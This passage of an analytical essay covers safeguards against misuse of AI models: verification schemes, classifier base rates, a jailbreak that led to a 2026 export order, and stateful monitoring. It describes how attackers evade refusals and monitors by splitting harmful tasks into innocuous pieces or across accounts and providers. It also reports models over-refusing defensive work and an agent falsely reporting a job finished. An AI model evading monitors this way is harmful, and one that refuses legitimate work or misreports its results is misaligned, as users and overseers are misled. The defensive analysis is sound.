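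Even a perfect check would approve the recruiter who requests the program in March. It would not stop the former colleague who misuses the program in September, because the colleague never applies for verification. The service's records might help investigators find out who first requested the program, but that would lead them to the recruiter.

Wybitul's claim that access controls make it much harder to do harmful work in pieces also holds better for virology than for programming. A developer can restrict a specialised piece of virology without troubling many people, but restricting the pieces of the mailing program would trouble many. Wybitul accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs.

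Verification is most useful at a targeting step that honest professionals also need, such as adapting a flaw-finding tool to attack an unfamiliar product. Under such a policy, everyone can get the general tool, but only verified testers can get help adapting it. Using the invented figures from earlier, someone who wanted to misuse the tool would lose 380 hours, while most professionals would lose only the time it takes to apply for verification.

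### Privacy and the power to decide

A verification scheme links a person's real name to their requests, which may include unpublished research or details of an employer's security weaknesses. These records could leak, or a government could demand them. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and log analysis that protects users' identities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

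For large customers, Anthropic offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in storage the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs, but by default the customer's own staff carry out any human review. This protects trade secrets but weakens oversight, because a dishonest company would be reviewing its own alerts. It also doesn't protect an independent researcher who has sent Anthropic a passport and a selfie. A policy can reduce the risk for individuals by requiring the AI provider to delete the documents and store only the result of the identity check with the account.

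The other objection is that a few companies get to choose who can defend themselves with the best tools. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion, and OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The US government also helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier, and in June it showed that it could cut off foreigners altogether. Better identity records might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans that month, but they would also have made it easier to exclude everyone else.

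The companies can reply that the alternatives are worse. If they refused everyone, they would still be deciding who gets help, and if they released the models without safeguards, attackers would get them too. Rejected applicants can still use the general models, and Anthropic lets those it rejects reapply after seven days. The companies' power to decide who gets a given capability may also be temporary, because open-weight models have recently been only months behind on cyber tasks, though a defender may need help during those months.

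These replies justify having a scheme but not giving the developer unlimited discretion over it. The judges who first ruled for Daniel Bernstein objected to export officials' almost unlimited power to refuse a licence. American free-speech law doesn't bind a private company in the same way, but a rejected defender faces a similar problem. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A developer could hold its own scheme to that standard by giving reasons for each rejection and having someone who wasn't involved in the decision hear appeals. It could also give notice before withdrawing access, except in cases of suspected misuse or a legal order.

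## Set how much harmless work to block

A safety classifier applies any rule imperfectly, so it blocks some honest people and lets through some who intend misuse. The developer can make the classifier stricter or looser, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. The best setting depends largely on how rare misuse is among the people who make a given request.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

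In the earlier example, 20 of every 10,000 people who asked for a mailing program were phishing. The real share is unknown and could be far lower across a large service. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 such requests, 50 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious requests (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

The classifier catches 45 misusers and misses five. It also blocks about 10,000 of the 999,950 honest people, so only 0.45% of the people it blocks are misusers.

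Bayes' rule gives the same result in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of misusers to honest people before any classification, here 50 to 999,950, or about 1 to 20,000. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a misuser is to produce the evidence than an honest person is. For a flag from this classifier, it is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 90 to 20,000, or about 1 to 222. For a flagged person to have an even chance of being a misuser, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 20,000. A classifier with 90% recall would reach that only if it wrongly flagged no more than one harmless request in about 22,000.

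A second classifier greatly improves the results if it is as accurate as the first and fully independent of it. When it reviews everything the first one flags, the likelihood ratios multiply to 8,100, and the pair catches about 40 misusers and blocks about 100 honest people. Most of the blocked people are still honest, and two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably share many of their mistakes.

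The numbers are very different at the targeting step. Suppose 1,000 people ask for messages that are tailored to a company's staff and appear to come from a colleague. One in 20 is malicious, and the rest are preparing security training or something similar. The prior odds are 1 to 19, so a flagged request has an even chance of being malicious if the classifier's likelihood ratio is only 19. The first classifier easily exceeds that.

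| | Mailing programs | Targeting requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious requests | 50 | 50 |
| Malicious requests caught | 45 | 45 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| Chance that a blocked person is a misuser | 0.45% | 83% |
| Likelihood ratio needed for an even chance | About 20,000 | 19 |

Blocking is worthwhile when the posterior odds exceed *C*/*H*, where *C* is the cost of a wrongful block to an honest person and *H* is the harm that a correct block prevents. The threshold is therefore an even chance only when *C* and *H* are equal. If *C* is $10 and *H* is $1,000, the classifier for mailing programs costs honest people about $100,000 to prevent $45,000 of harm. If *H* were $10,000, the classifier would prevent $450,000 of harm and be worth using. But *H* includes only harm that the block prevents, and most phishing crews would get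 the mailing program elsewhere, so for them *H* is close to zero.

### The safety margin

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes setting this threshold so low that the classifier also blocks requests the company knows are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Because a request has to look clearly safe to get through, the classifier misses fewer harmful ones.

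The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only unlock work inside the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. With a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the classifier probably gains nothing dangerous.

When misuse is rare, widening the margin blocks many honest people for each extra misuser it catches. Suppose that a stricter setting raises recall from 90% to 98% and the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. Among the mailing program requests, it catches four more misusers and blocks about 40,000 more honest people, or 10,000 for each extra misuser. Among the targeting requests, it also catches four more misusers but blocks only 38 more honest people.

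For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. Anthropic later published the four categories that the model's cybersecurity classifiers try to separate:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading antivirus software, delivering malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
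| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, reading logs, taking malware apart | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The rule on flaw-finding includes the availability test, because a request moves to a lower category once other models can do the same work. The mailing program mostly falls outside these classifiers. Anthropic excludes web scraping and fraud without malware from their scope, though it has separate classifiers for some of the excluded subjects. It prohibits phishing messages that install spyware and leaves fake invoices to other safeguards.

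### Refuse, answer in part or hand over

*C* depends partly on what an honest person still gets after a block. A full refusal gives them nothing, while a partial answer, such as OpenAI's safe completions, gives them whatever the developer considers safe. For software, a partial answer may have to allow some stages of the work and block others. For example, the model could find a flaw and suggest a repair but not write the attack.

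A service can also send a blocked request to a weaker model. When Fable 5's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as capable but less so in biology.

Handing requests to a weaker model makes sense only where that model is nearly as good for honest work and much worse for harm. In the example, suppose that it does honest work 80% as well. The cost of a wrongful block then falls from $10 to $2, so 10,000 of them cost $20,000. That is worthwhile if the policy still prevents $45,000 of harm, but if the weaker model also serves misusers 80% as well, the policy prevents only $9,000. The weaker model may be different enough in biology, where most people ask about symptoms or homework, but not for the mailing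 program, which either model could write.

Users should know when a model restricts their harmless work. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic restricted help with developing frontier language models without telling the people affected. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company soon apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", made the restriction visible, and warned that false positives might rise as it refined the classifiers. Hiding a restriction makes it harder for misusers to learn how to avoid it. But an honest user who receives a poor answer doesn't know to try another model or report a mistake, so the developer misses complaints it needs to correct the classifier.

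### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, along with the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws with an essentially ordinary request to repair code. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed the issue with US officials.

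On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the is-informed letter that barred foreign nationals from accessing either model without a licence. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and ran the same tests on weaker models. Models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

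Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, and it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figure for the increase, but requests to repair code are so common that even a small rise in the false positive rate would affect many people.

The government first eased the order with a second letter on 26 June, which exempted certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records that the department ended the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

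By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier kept very little from misusers, because several other models could do the same work. One of them was Opus 4.8, which receives the requests that Fable's classifier blocks. Someone using the technique can still get the flaws from Opus 4.8 unless its own safeguards stop the request. The classifier may have helped to end the order and may give some protection against variants of the technique that go further, but it hindered honest programmers.

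### The arguments over the order

According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the letter cited the government's power over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities, and an outside company had got past them within three days. Officials who didn't yet know how far the technique reached had some reason to assume the worst.

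Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule requiring recalls over such findings would stop almost all new releases.

Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. SC Media reports that 126 signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. The signatories argued that the technique allowed only secure code review, that defenders need such help to fix old code before attackers find its flaws, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar rules on intrusion software, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She found the technique simple. Fortune (2026) reports that she judged Fable's value to defenders greater than the risk.

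Even some people who disliked the order criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, objected that some signatories now played down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway.

The letter called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5. But the case against the order doesn't depend on that claim, because a model can have exceptional abilities while a particular jailbreak unlocks only ordinary ones. The order treated the jailbreak as if it had unlocked all of the model's abilities, but Anthropic's evidence indicates that it hadn't. That evidence comes from a company defending its own product. Anthropic adds that researchers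 at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order also extended export law in three new ways, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

- **The item.** Earlier rules had covered a model's weights or source code. The letter appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify one.
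- **The export.** Foreign customers only sent requests to a model on Anthropic's service and received answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had taken the view that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.
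- **The reach.** One of the letter's two legal grounds concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The order applied to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for seeing a risk. It also offers a narrower reading, in which the department wanted to control dangerous outputs, not AI models in general. On the broad reading, any American company that lets foreigners use an AI product online might need a licence. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) said the order appeared to be a "significant new application" of export powers.

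Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company sued the government on 23 June and called the harm to its business "existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, its main legal basis, allows.

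Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the case ended without a ruling on whether the department can license remote use. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says every company building on American AI still faces the same threat. The government could presumably send a similar letter to another developer, and a better refusal policy can't rule that out.

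### A scale for jailbreaks

The trouble in June arose partly because the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The sum sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but can't lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at 0.

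Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The flaw became public in December 2021 and every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour now scores 0. The Amazon technique was very easy to use, but it would presumably also score 0 because weaker models reproduced its results.

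The scale rightly applies the availability test before any decision to tighten a classifier. But it has the same weakness as that test, because each powerful model a company releases raises the baseline and makes jailbreaks of every other model look less serious. Developers would also benefit from low scores for their own models, so it matters who does the scoring.

Anthropic has opened a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the programme much more transparent than usual, because researchers don't sign a secrecy agreement and can warn other developers. But the programme pays researchers nothing and covers only cybersecurity.

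### Narrowing the margin

Since the summer, Anthropic has reduced how much harmless biology work it blocks in Fable. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because the only alternative it saw was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It then wrote more detailed rules for the classifier, asked experts to comment on the harmless uses it should allow, and retrained the classifier. The new version, in use since 7 August, sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, Opus 5, in Anthropic's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to Opus 5.

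Anthropic told users of its programming agent to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in the next version, Fable 5.1. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though it still hands over requests to write exploits for them. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. The rule change is also a reversal, since the June order began with a report that Fable could find flaws.

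Safeguards still hinder some harmless work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two differ only in their safeguards, so the gap of about five points is a rough estimate of how much Fable's stricter ones hinder a programmer. Some of the gap may be chance, and the test may include security tasks that the safeguards are supposed to block.

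### What defenders lose

A classifier's average trigger rate across all users can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 sessions involve security work, and that a classifier triggers in 4,000 of those and in 500 others. It triggers in 4.5% of sessions overall but in 80% of the security sessions. Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% is consistent with this kind of outcome. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that in his company's testing, legitimate security prompts triggered Fable 5's safeguards significantly more often than that. Common terms, such as the standard label for a publicly known flaw, were often enough to trigger them.

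Campbell and colleagues found a 12.2% refusal rate in the student competition. This is a false positive rate for defensive work with older models, and it is 12 times the rate in the invented example. The models refused 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities and 18.9% of requests about responding to an attack in progress. A person can rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail, and may even report the job as finished while the system is still exposed.

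A model that refuses harmless work can delay an emergency response, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company lost time switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Bianco, who writes for the security company Cisco Talos, points out that few organisations could have switched so quickly. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a substitute ready.

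The safeguard may have been set well, because an attacker might ask for the same analysis. But the refusal came at a time when wrongly blocking a request would do more harm than usual. A developer could reduce that harm by approving incident responders in advance through a trusted-access scheme, since few of them will have time to apply during an attack.

### Scores that count wrongful refusals

A model that refused everything would get full marks on a test of only harmful requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index published on 1 December that avoids this problem by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. It draws on five tests, including one for excessive refusal and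 one for whether models still refuse when users try common adversarial techniques. The company tests closed models through their developers' services, and runs open-weight models without any safety classifiers, as someone misusing them could.

The index is of limited use for general-purpose tools because Artificial Analysis deliberately began with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out subjects where the right answer depends heavily on context. A model could score well on it and still handle requests from penetration testers badly.

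Its weighting also suits common misuse better than rare misuse. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones, while another refuses 95% and answers 99%. An index that gives more weight to refusals ranks the first model higher. With the million requests for mailing programs, the first model would stop about two more misusers than the second but turn away about 40,000 more honest people. Before using such a score to set a classifier, developers should recalculate it using the share of misuse in their own traffic, separately for each kind of request.

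## Join up requests that arrive in pieces

A classifier that checks each request separately can miss a harmful task split into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-documented case, an operation that the company noticed that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

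Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The group gave Claude what Anthropic calls "small, seemingly innocent tasks", without the context that would have revealed their purpose. The group also claimed that the work was defensive testing by a legitimate security firm, which should have counted for very little under the knowledge standard. The group relied mostly on free security tools, so a rule against custom malware would not have covered most of the work.

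Anthropic reports that the attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several a second. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and warning victims as they found them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes this as stitching together evidence from separate sessions. Combining the evidence exposed an operation that no single task revealed, but the group's pace had also made it easy to notice. A phishing crew that sent three requests a week from three accounts would create no such burst of activity.

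### How much the pieces help

Monitoring for split requests is worth its cost only if those requests give misusers something they couldn't get otherwise. Uplift measures this. It is the extra success a misuser gains from a model over what other available means would give. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define it for a set of harmful tasks as

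uplift = *r*(with the guarded model) − *r*(weak model alone)

where *r* is the misuse rate, the share of tasks that the misuser completes correctly, and the weak model is one without safeguards. Uplift puts a number on the availability test. For the mailing program it is close to zero, since a weak model can write the program too.

The 2025 benchmark used questions that were too hard for weak models. A weak model divided each question into parts, put the parts to a guarded model and combined the answers. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the harmful questions when asked directly, but 48% of the harmless-looking parts. With that help, the weak model got up to 51% of the original questions right. If it would have scored 25% alone, the same as guessing among four options, the uplift was about 26 percentage points. Asking GPT-5 directly would have been worse than guessing, because a refusal counts as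 a wrong answer.

Splitting helped most with models that reliably refused harmful questions. The success rate rose from 3% to 46% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 78% to 81% with o3-mini, which already answered most of the harmful questions correctly. Splitting made results worse on a separate set of questions that models answer willingly, so the gain came from getting past refusals rather than from tackling a hard problem in small steps.

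These figures come from only fifty multiple-choice biology questions, and choosing the right option is very different from carrying out an attack. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that guarded models refused and weak models usually got wrong, so the set probably shows more uplift than harmful questions in general would. They also treated the answer that several strong models agreed on as correct. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and the weak models that misusers can download have improved since then.

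Agents have the same weakness. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, six of the seven agents refused 88.3–96.4% of harmful tasks given whole, but only 5.5–16.6% of those split into pieces. Splitting also raised the share of tasks these six fully completed from at most 2.8% to 42.7–68.3%.

There is less evidence from real misuse, but it supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an Iranian user was building phishing pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller, later sessions.

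### Remembering what an account has asked

Stateful monitoring means judging a request together with earlier requests, sessions or accounts. The simplest version keeps a history for each account. If a monitor covers only the latest requests, older ones soon drop out, so Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model judge the list.

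The results are given as AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A standard safety classifier that read one request at a time scored 0.60 on split requests, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of split requests raised its score on them to 0.76. Keeping a history of requests raised the AUC of a larger model from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised the trained classifier's only from 0.76 to 0.79. A history is therefore most useful to a monitor that can work out what the requests have in common.

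This method fails if a misuser spreads the requests over several accounts. Opening accounts takes effort and may require new payment details, and switching between them can itself look suspicious. But a well-funded group can overcome these obstacles.

### Joining requests across accounts

The system that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues published in May 2026 compares requests from different accounts while the service is running. It works in five steps:

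1. **Score the request.** A small language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Find similar requests.** The system converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares this with the average for each existing group of requests. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if no group is close enough.
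3. **Keep the evidence.** Each group stores its most suspicious requests and drops duplicates.
4. **Decide whether to look closer.** The system calls a second judge if the new request has a high score, or if its group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious ones.
5. **Judge them together.** The second judge reads the new request beside the group's most suspicious earlier ones, then allows or refuses it.

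Suppose an ordinary monitor blocks a request at a score of 0.8, and a group of requests goes to the second judge when its five highest scores add up to at least 2. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.45, would all get past the monitor. Their scores add up to 2.25, so the group would go to the second judge.

In the experiments, the same small model did both the scoring and the second judging, so the improvement came from giving the judge more evidence rather than from using a more capable model.

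Grouping past requests keeps the system fast. If a service has a million of them in 2,000 groups, the system compares a new request with 2,000 group averages instead of a million texts. Few requests go to the second judge, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

### What happens as traffic grows

To test the system, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack in which a weaker model directed several GPT-5.2 agents that each saw only part of the job. The weaker model solved 37 to 40% of a set of hard hacking exercises this way, and none of them alone. A standard monitor caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds. The researchers then hid the attacks among harmless conversations from public collections of coding and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, and each harmless conversation in which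 it refused something as a false positive.

| Harmless traffic, compared with harmful | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times, stricter setting | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 times, stricter setting | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

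The stateful monitor did better at both traffic levels, but the researchers found that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. With ten times as much harmless traffic, the standard monitor missed 25% of attacks and the stateful one missed 13 to 19%, between a quarter and a half fewer. With 100 times as much, the standard monitor missed 45% and the stateful one missed 34%, about a quarter fewer. The comparison is rough because the false positive rates differ between the two levels.

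In heavier traffic, the stateful monitor also had to disrupt more harmless conversations to catch most attacks. At the lower traffic level, it could catch up to 87.2% of attacks while disrupting about 3% of harmless conversations. At the higher level, it had to disrupt 4.3% of them to catch 85% of attacks.

The base-rate problem applies here too. In the researchers' example of the higher level, 272 harmful conversations are mixed with 27,200 harmless ones, so a false positive rate of 1.47% disrupts about 400 harmless conversations. A real service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A developer can improve the ratio by running the monitor only on sensitive work, such as adapting attack tools or writing messages that pose as someone else.

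Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor over two months, with full access to its workings. They found that related requests could end up in separate groups, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a group's memory and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to reduce both problems. They also found that it caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same jailbreak across accounts. They accept that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

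### What the joined-up requests have to show

Joining requests helps only if the policy would refuse the combined request. Suppose a phishing crew uses three accounts to get a page reader, a list cleaner and a mail sender. Even a perfect monitor that joined the three requests would find only an ordinary mailing program, which the policy allows anyone to have.

The monitor is more useful when one piece reveals the purpose of the others. If one of the three accounts also uploads a template made to look like a bank's, the joined-up requests show a phishing campaign. Anthropic reports that a buyer in Russia used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Each request looked ordinary, but the buyer also had Claude write briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anyone who read the briefings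 and the requests for quotes together would have had the "awareness of a high probability" that American law requires.

But similar requests can come from different people. The 10,000 people who ask for the mailing program each month would probably fall into one or a few groups. If some phishing crews are among them, the second judge could read the recruiter's request beside theirs and refuse him because of what strangers had asked. Evidence from a group should therefore be enough to justify a closer look, but the service should find another connection, such as shared files or payment details, before it treats several accounts as one campaign.

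### When the alarm comes

A monitor can correctly identify an attack but at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, tested this in October 2026 with simulated transcripts of agents. For split requests, they defined a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In the simulated phishing attack described earlier, the agent commits to sending the email at message 25 and mails the stolen data at message 68, so an alarm at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 would be too late.

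The monitors were good at telling harmful runs from harmless ones. One that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.95, meaning that in about 95 of 100 random pairs of one harmful and one harmless run, it would score the harmful run higher. When set to flag at most 10% of harmless runs, it flagged 94% of harmful ones. But its first alarm fell inside the harm window in only 43% of harmful runs. Across the monitors that judged the agent's actions, this figure ranged from 33% to 50%.

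During the window, the service has evidence to justify a block and can still prevent the harm. Before the window opens, the agent has done only preparatory work that an honest user might also want, so a reviewer may find nothing that justifies a block. After it closes, the service can ban the user and warn the victims, but it can't get the stolen data back.

Almost all the badly timed alarms came too early. This is less serious than it first looks, because an early block still stops an attack, and the 10% limit on alarms in harmless runs already restricts how many honest people the monitor disrupts. When the researchers also accepted alarms up to four messages before the window, the share of well-timed alarms rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked. An early alarm is useful for prompting the service to watch a session more closely, but it is a poor basis for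 a ban.

There are stronger reasons for caution about the headline figures. A 10% limit on false alarms would let the monitor disrupt one honest session in ten, which few services could accept. The researchers also chose the best timing thresholds on the same runs they used to report results. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of well-timed alarms fell by about 12 points on average. One language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools. Even a monitor given only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, which suggests the harm was not very well hidden.

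Most of the models tested as monitors also flagged 28 to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense if the monitor's job is to stop the agent, but if its job is to watch accounts, a refused request to rob pensioners is good evidence about the user, who may ask again in smaller pieces. If the model wrongly refused a defender, though, the monitor would be flagging a legitimate user.

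Early detection matters more as agents get faster. If an agent takes two actions a second and a reviewer needs an hour to look at an alert, the agent can take 7,200 more actions before the review is done. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that their stateful monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard one, but no human could review alerts as fast as such an agent acts. A service could automatically pause a suspicious session and have a person decide whether to resume it. A wrongly flagged user would have to wait about an hour but would keep their account.

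### What the service never sees

A developer can join up only the requests that reach its own service. Even in the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude. If someone planning harm gets one piece from Anthropic, another from OpenAI and a third from a search engine, none of the three receives every request.

Some misusers already work this way. Anthropic describes a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Some of these scientists were working on making a virus more transmissible. The developer set up the platform to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so each refusal made the work less visible to Anthropic without necessarily stopping it.

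Companies can share what they learn. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban, and the tip led Anthropic to a network producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya. This kind of sharing depends on one company first recognising a misuser. When each company has only a harmless-looking piece, none has a reason to warn the others. Finding those cases would require companies to pool ordinary users' requests, which would be far more intrusive.

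Monitoring can also come too late to affect a finished tool. In another of Anthropic's cases, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work, but the platform kept running because it uses local computers and local models.

The consultant had a harmful aim while using Claude, so better monitoring might have caught the project sooner. But no monitoring would reveal the September fraud, because the recruiter has no harmful aim in March and his former colleague never uses Claude.

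Open-weight models leave a similar gap, because a misuser who runs one privately leaves no record with its developer. Misusers can also do the sensitive work on a private model and send only harmless pieces to a guarded one. One Chinese user in Anthropic's report ran a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. By the time Anthropic banned a weapons group in Yemen, the group had built simulation software that no longer needed Claude.

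Other organisations can see some of what a model developer can't. Anthropic may notice people preparing an influence campaign, but it can't follow the campaign once the posts go out. A social network can see those posts, though not the preparation.

### How long to keep the records

A stateful monitor has to store people's conversations. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and point out that its false alarms are an ethical problem as well as a technical one. Comparing accounts goes further than keeping one account's history, because one person's requests then affect how the service treats strangers.

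Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, so if a misuser spread the pieces over three months, the first could be deleted before the last arrived. Keeping everything for a year would catch more of these cases, but it would also expose far more unpublished research, company code and details of people's personal problems to leaks and government demands.

The monitors described here can work from a list of each user's 30 most suspicious requests, without storing a full history. But those requests are also the ones that would embarrass or endanger people most if they leaked, since a novelist's questions about poison would be near the top of the list. A policy could require the service to delete low-scoring requests within days and suspicious ones after a fixed period, unless an investigator records a reason to keep them. It could also limit who may read the stored text.

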